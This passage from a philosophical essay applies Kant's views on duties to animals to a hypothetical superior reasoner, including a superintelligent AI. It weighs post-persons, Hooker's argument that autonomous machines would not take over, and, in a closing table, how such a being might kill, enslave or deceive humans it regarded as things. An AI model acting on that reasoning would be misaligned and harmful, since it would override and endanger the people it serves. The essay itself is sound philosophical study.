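The other advantage concerns what makes a duty binding. O'Neill (1997), in *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism*, points out that all ethical reasoning is centred on human beings in the sense that it has to address agents who can act on it. It need not favour them, and she thinks that reasoning from obligations gives us quite strong reasons to protect individual animals, though these fall short of everything that opponents of speciesism hope to establish. She also has doubts about the alternatives, including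 the claim that nature contains values that we simply discover.

Her point fits Müller's theory well, since he also starts from the agent. It is more of a problem for Wood and Cholbi, who have to explain why a fragment of reason, or a cheetah's welfare, should move someone who doesn't already care about it. Timmermann presses Wood on this, assuming that nobody can have an obligation without being able to find a motive for it, which for Kant is respect for the moral law. Since nothing essentially connects animals with reason, Timmermann doesn't see how respect for reason could motivate us to spare them. Kant avoids the difficulty because, on his view, the carter spares his horse for the sake of his own moral character, which every rational being has reason to care about.

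This advantage is real, but it leaves Kant open to Wood's objection about the kitten. Kant's argument can give every carter a reason to spare his horse, whether or not he cares about horses, only because the reason isn't about the horse. Denis, who defended that argument, has recommended Müller's book to Kantians in general, not only to those who want to establish duties to animals.

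## Would a superior reasoner owe duties to humans, or only duties concerning them?

On Kant's account, a carter's reasons to spare his horse do not depend on any claim the horse has against him. Leonard Nelson reversed the roles by asking whether we would let a far stronger and more intelligent being use us as mere means. We can also ask what such a being would owe us, according to Kant. Here, a superior reasoner is a being whose reasoning exceeds ours by at least as much as ours exceeds a horse's. It might be a visitor from another planet, an enhanced descendant of ours or a machine.

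### Kant's conditions, seen from above

In §16, Kant says we can owe duties only to a being that has a will and that we can meet in experience. Human beings would satisfy both conditions for a superior reasoner, just as they do for one another. Neither condition concerns intelligence. A mathematician must keep her promises to her slowest pupil as strictly as those to her cleverest colleague, because both can understand what a promise is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that for Kant basic moral status has no degrees, however far someone has developed the capacities that ground it. So if the moral law binds a superior reasoner, that reasoner owes duties *to* us.

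Kant came close to saying that a superior reasoner would owe duties to humans. In the 1786 essay with the story of the sheep, he writes that human beings became the equals of all rational beings, whatever their rank, when they claimed to be ends that nobody may use merely as means (8:114). Higher beings might surpass us beyond comparison in natural gifts, he says, but this would give them no right to do as they please with us. He adds that our equality with them does not rest on reason as a tool for satisfying our inclinations, so a being vastly better than we are at getting what it wanted would have no more standing than we have. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he says that not even God may use a human being merely as a means (5:131).

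### Saturn, the angels and God

Kant's earliest remarks on beings above us are less reassuring, because they make accountability depend on intelligence. In a 1755 book on the origin of the solar system, he guessed that the inhabitants of other planets have quicker minds the farther they live from the sun. He borrowed Alexander Pope's image of higher beings who look at Newton as we look at an ape. He also wondered whether creatures near the sun might be too dull to be responsible for their actions and those far from it too wise to sin, so that only the people of Earth, and perhaps of Mars, were at risk of sinning. But Kant wrote this thirty years before the *Groundwork*, and he was asking who can sin, not whom others may use.

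Kant returned to other planets in a note to his *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). Perhaps each individual there fulfils its whole nature in one lifetime, he suggests, whereas humans can do so only as a species, over many generations. He adds that if we do what nature has set us to do, we may flatter ourselves that we do not rank low among our neighbours. Kant is ranking achievements here, so a low rank would not take away the equality he asserted two years later.

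Kant thinks God has no duties, because a duty constrains a will that might want to do otherwise, and God's holy will never does. The *Groundwork* allows for a sovereign in the kingdom of ends to whom duty does not apply, but only a being with unlimited power and no needs could hold that position (4:434). A superior reasoner that needed electricity, or that could be tempted, would not qualify. Even if it did, we would not be in the horse's position, because a holy will always treats persons as the law requires.

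Needs also matter to the duty to help others, as in Barbara Herman's case of the angels. Sebo's answer to that case covers only angels who have some needs. By Herman's reasoning, a superior reasoner without needs might have to be honest with us and respect our choices, yet have no duty to feed us in a famine. Kant does not draw this conclusion, and he might have resisted it, since he believed that God, who needs nothing, wills the happiness of those who deserve it.

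### Could there be persons above persons?

We might not be the moral equals of a superior reasoner if full moral status required more than human beings have. Bioethicists have debated this possibility in connection with genes, drugs or implants that might one day improve human minds. They call beings with a higher moral status than persons *post-persons*.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there could be post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons. As Neiders (2015) explains in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, Buchanan prefers a model of moral status that comes from Kant. On this model, a being's status depends on whether it has the capacity "for practical rationality or for engaging in practices of mutual accountability", and having more of that capacity makes no difference. Neiders compares this to a driving licence, which gives good and bad drivers the same rights.

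The philosopher Nicholas Agar replies that this threshold may be weak. Moderate improvements above it would change nothing, but an enormous improvement might take a being across another threshold. Neiders doubts that defining a new kind of threshold is enough to settle the matter. The answer depends on whether accountability is something a being either has or lacks, and he leaves that question open.

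A Kantian has reason to think that a superior reasoner would owe duties to humans. On Kant's view, a person can bind others because her reason has the same standing as theirs in laying down the moral law, so her status does not depend on how well she scores on some ability. A superior reasoner might understand the law better than we do and obey it more reliably, but it is hard to see how this could give it more authority to make the law. David DeGrazia argued that enhanced beings might surpass us morally. Buchanan replies in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* that they would be more admirable than we are but would not have a higher status. We already make this distinction among people. We admire someone who has given a kidney to a stranger, but we don't think this entitles her to take one from us.

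Agar responds that we should expect to be unable to describe a higher status, because we would lack the capacities on which it rests. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly suggests that, just as a sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, we may be unable to conceive of some property that gives its possessors a higher standing. He notes that people who think standing rests on only one thing can dismiss this possibility, while people who accept several grounds have no clear reason to think humans have all of them. Kant can dismiss it because he thinks only one thing counts, but that view also excludes animals. Anyone who rejects it in order to include horses loses this reason for denying that post-persons could have a higher standing.

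Many people justify their treatment of animals by pointing to a gap in mental capacities. If such a gap puts horses below us, an equally large gap ought to put us below a superior reasoner. In *Cognitive disability and cognitive enhancement*, McMahan (2009) examines whether common beliefs about the moral status of animals, fetuses and people with severe cognitive disabilities are consistent. He argues that the possibility of enhancement makes some of the problems worse, but also helps us understand why people are inviolable. Kant avoids the problem about the gap because he thinks a horse lacks reason altogether, while a slow human being does not. But he then has difficulty with human beings who also lack reason.

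Even if post-persons are possible, their existence would not reduce us to the position of Kant's horse. Buchanan distinguishes moral *standing*, which a being has if it counts in its own right, from moral *status*, which is how much it counts compared with others. The debate about post-persons concerns status. Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons because he fears they would be justified in sacrificing us for great benefits to themselves, and not only in emergencies. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons could exist but disputes that creating them would be wrong. If the harms to us need to be outweighed, they count for something, whereas on Kant's view an animal's pain does not. To show that it owed us nothing, a superior reasoner would have to show that we have no will that can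 bind it, not just that it has some further ability.

Beings who owed us duties might still exclude us from power. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas notes that adults may run political institutions that children and some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand or take part in. "Superenhanced" beings might likewise have the right to set up institutions too complex for us. Kant's passive citizens were similarly owed duties but excluded from power. But Kant called a government that treats its subjects like children, and decides for them how to be happy, the worst despotism imaginable (8:290–291). He would object even if the ruler were right about what would make them happy, because he thinks each person may seek happiness in her own way. So a superior reasoner could not justify running our lives by saying that it knew better.

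### If it doubts that our wills are free

For Kant, only a free will can bind others, and he admits that nobody can prove any will is free. Timmermann uses this against Korsgaard's claims about animals, arguing that if our own freedom is doubtful in theory, animals' freedom must be even more doubtful. A superior reasoner could say the same about us. It might predict everything we do from the state of our brains and conclude that our wills are not free.

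Kant writes that if we knew a man's motives and circumstances completely, we could calculate his conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free (5:99). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is possible because anyone deciding what to do has to treat the decision as up to him, whatever he believes about causes. In the same way, a biologist can look for the purpose of an organ without believing that anyone designed it. This applies to the superior reasoner as well, because it has no better proof of its own freedom than of ours. Kant says we must ascribe the idea of freedom to every rational being that has a will (4:448), so a reasoner that presumed itself free but refused to presume that we are would be inconsistent.

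In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) describes a household robot that does not wash the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. Hooker thinks the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent even if she knows its program well enough to predict its behaviour, as long as she can also explain that behaviour by the robot's reasons. By the same argument, a superior reasoner that could predict our behaviour could still rationally regard us as agents if it could also explain what we do by our reasons.

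It is less clear that the reasoner *must* see us this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant's arguments for regarding other people as persons are less developed than those about how each of us must regard himself, and often rely on analogy. Hooker is unsure whether the strongest argument that we must recognise an agent applies beyond human beings, so he claims only that if we choose to interact with machines as though they were agents, we are committed to regarding them as agents. A superior reasoner could avoid this commitment by managing us as engineers manage a river, without ever conversing with us. Hooker observes that people have at various times refused to regard humans of another race or religion as moral agents, although the behaviour of those humans clearly had reasons behind it.

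Unlike a horse, however, we could object. If the reasoner were about to use a woman for its own purposes, she could tell it that it was wronging her and explain why. Kant's dog, "incapable of judgment", can never give this kind of evidence. The reasoner might suspect that she was only imitating a person, as the encyclopedia warns that artificial agents might do, but it would need a reason besides her lower intelligence.

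The reasoner would have a ground for denying that it owes us duties if it discovered that we were like the animals Timmermann imagined, which can think but only watch their own actions. Our deliberation would then never cause anything, and we would invent our reasons after our brains had already acted. Hooker mentions experiments in which a scanner detects changes in the brain a few seconds before a person decides to move a finger. He denies that this rules out agency, since an action can have physical causes and still be explained by reasons. But if someone did prove that we were only spectators, we would be things by Kant's criterion. Timmermann asks whether it really takes "full practical autonomy to be 'counted in'", and the question is harder to dismiss when we imagine ourselves as the spectators.

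The superior reasoner might be a spectator too, such as a machine that could answer any question about the world, including what the moral law requires of people, but never decided to do anything. It would have no duties, and on Kant's criterion nobody could owe it any.

### If it is clever but not bound by the law

An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) contrasts two views of what a superintelligent being would want. On the Kantian view, gaining knowledge should change a being's desires, and the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. On the view derived from David Hume, a being can have any desires, however much it knows. According to the essay, popular debate favors the Humean view, partly because a superintelligence might develop from programs for making paperclips, fighting wars or playing chess, and it seems ridiculous to expect them all to want the same things.

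Kant's own position here is closer to Hume's than the label suggests. In a note in the *Religion*, he says that the most rational being in the world might work out the best way to satisfy its inclinations without even suspecting that there is a moral law (6:26). So he thought a being could be extremely clever without being a person in his sense, and the paperclip maker may be such a being.

Kant tries to show that a free will must be subject to the moral law, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a gap in his argument, since it is unclear why such a will could not follow only the principle of taking effective means to its ends. He later described our awareness that the law binds us as a "fact of reason". Kant would have nothing to appeal to if a reasoner lacked this awareness.

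Hooker tries to close the gap with an argument about reasons:

1. If a reason justifies an act for me, it justifies the act for anyone to whom it applies.
2. So when I act for a reason, I adopt a policy for everyone.
3. If I override another agent's autonomy for some reason, that agent could conceivably have the same reason to override mine.
4. So I endorse the violation of my own autonomy, which contradicts my decision to act.
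5. Behaviour that rests on contradictory reasons is not really action.

He concludes that all true actions are ethical, and that autonomous machines would not "take over" and oppress us even if we were less intelligent than they are.

Step 5 makes this conclusion true by definition. Under that definition, even a poisoner who has planned his crime for a year would not count as acting. The encyclopedia describes a similar reading of Kant, on which immoral acts are never free, as implausible. Even if we accept the definition, it implies only that a machine that oppressed us would not be autonomous in Hooker's sense, not that a superintelligent machine would be autonomous. Hooker accepts that some machines, like some children, will turn out to be "clever scoundrels", and he wants safeguards.

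Step 3 also works less well for a superior reasoner than for people. It might use us because it is far more capable than we are, a reason no human could have for using it. Consistency would then require only that it let a still more capable being use it. A Kantian could answer that the reasoner cannot will this, because it wants its plans to succeed and such a being might wreck them. That seems right if the reasoner might meet such a being, but a reasoner that was sure it never would could accept the policy without endangering its plans.

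Hooker holds that interfering with an unethical plan does not violate anyone's autonomy, because an unethical plan has no coherent reasons behind it. A superior reasoner would find contradictions in our plans that we had missed, so Hooker's principles would let it stop us more often than we stop one another. He requires that the interference prevent only the unethical behaviour. This limit would protect us from being locked up but not from constant correction.

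A superior reasoner that is not bound by the moral law has no duties at all, including duties *with regard to* us. It could harm us, as a hurricane can, but it could not wrong us. The encyclopedia argues that we should regard AI systems in this way for the foreseeable future, and that the people who design, fund and use them remain responsible for what happens. It also argues that we are nowhere near creating artificial persons, because an artificial person would have to see itself as bound by standards it imposes on itself and as able to go beyond its instructions. A machine's success at difficult problems does not show that it sees itself this way.

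Few of the philosophers who apply Kant to AI ask what machines would owe us. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems may soon matter morally for their own sake, but sets aside the question of what humans and AI systems would owe each other. *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* (Benossi and Bernecker, 2022) argues that we may prevent robots from becoming moral persons if our intention is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature. If Kant is right, this choice has a drawback, since a robot that is not a person can't owe us anything. Hooker thinks that autonomous machines would be the best kind to have, and he accepts that we could not throw one away when we wanted a newer one.

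### If it had only duties with regard to us

If, for one of these reasons, a superior reasoner took us to be things but still had duties to itself and its equals, it would apply to us the rules Kant gives for animals at 6:443. Kant never considers this case, and in the table, human beings take the place of the horse.

| Kant's rule about animals | What the reasoner could do to people | What it could not do |
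|---|---|---|
| We may kill them quickly and without torment | Kill anyone painlessly, for any purpose | Kill people slowly or in agony |
| We may make them work within their strength, at work we must also put up with | Make people work for life without pay or consent | Work people to exhaustion |
| We may not perform agonising experiments for mere speculation when there is another way | Perform agonising experiments for a useful purpose | Torture people to satisfy its curiosity when it could learn the same thing otherwise |
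| We should be grateful for long service | Discard people who had never served it | Discard an old servant |

Painless killing would be harder with people than with pigs, because people who knew what was coming would be terrified. A superior reasoner could solve this by keeping us ignorant, and Kant's strict ban on lying might not stop it from doing so. Timmermann notes that we deceive animals when we lure them into traps, and that the harm to the animal matters morally there, not the deception as such. A reasoner who owed us nothing might think the same about falsely reassuring us.

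Even these rules depend on facts about human beings that might not hold for the reasoner. A machine might detect pain perfectly without being troubled by it, in which case it would have no sympathy that cruelty could dull.

A being without feelings might still have habits, and if tormenting us made it more likely to mistreat its equals, a Kantian could extend the ban to cover that. But the extension depends on a spillover that Nozick doubted would occur in people who can draw distinctions. The example of violent films answers him only for beings whose feelings can change despite what they know, which a superior reasoner might not be. If it could keep its treatment of us from affecting its treatment of its equals, Nozick's doubt would be justified in its case.

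A superior reasoner might also have sympathy without needing it. If it always did its duty to its equals without sympathy's help, it could let its sympathy wither and lose nothing that Kant thinks important. Among beings that owed us nothing, those that most reliably did their duty to one another would then be the freest to torment us. A Kantian can reply that no finite being should be so sure of itself, since Kant thinks we cannot fully know our own motives. This is good advice for people, but a machine that could inspect its own workings might have better grounds for confidence.

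If the reasoner had no equals, the lecture's argument would fail, because it would have nobody to become hard towards. The published argument still applies to the castaway on his island, but he grew up among people and might meet them again. Kant calls sympathy serviceable in our relations *with other people*, and a reasoner that had never met another person and never would could have no use for it. A defender who insisted that the reasoner still ought to keep itself in good moral condition would have to explain why that requires sympathy, when the only beings it could sympathise with are humans, to whom it supposedly owes nothing.

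Kant's reason for sparing crystals and plants might still apply to a solitary reasoner without sympathy. If the reasoner could find us beautiful without wanting to use us, it would owe it to itself not to destroy us pointlessly. That duty would still allow it to destroy us for a purpose, as people cut down a beautiful wood when they need the timber.
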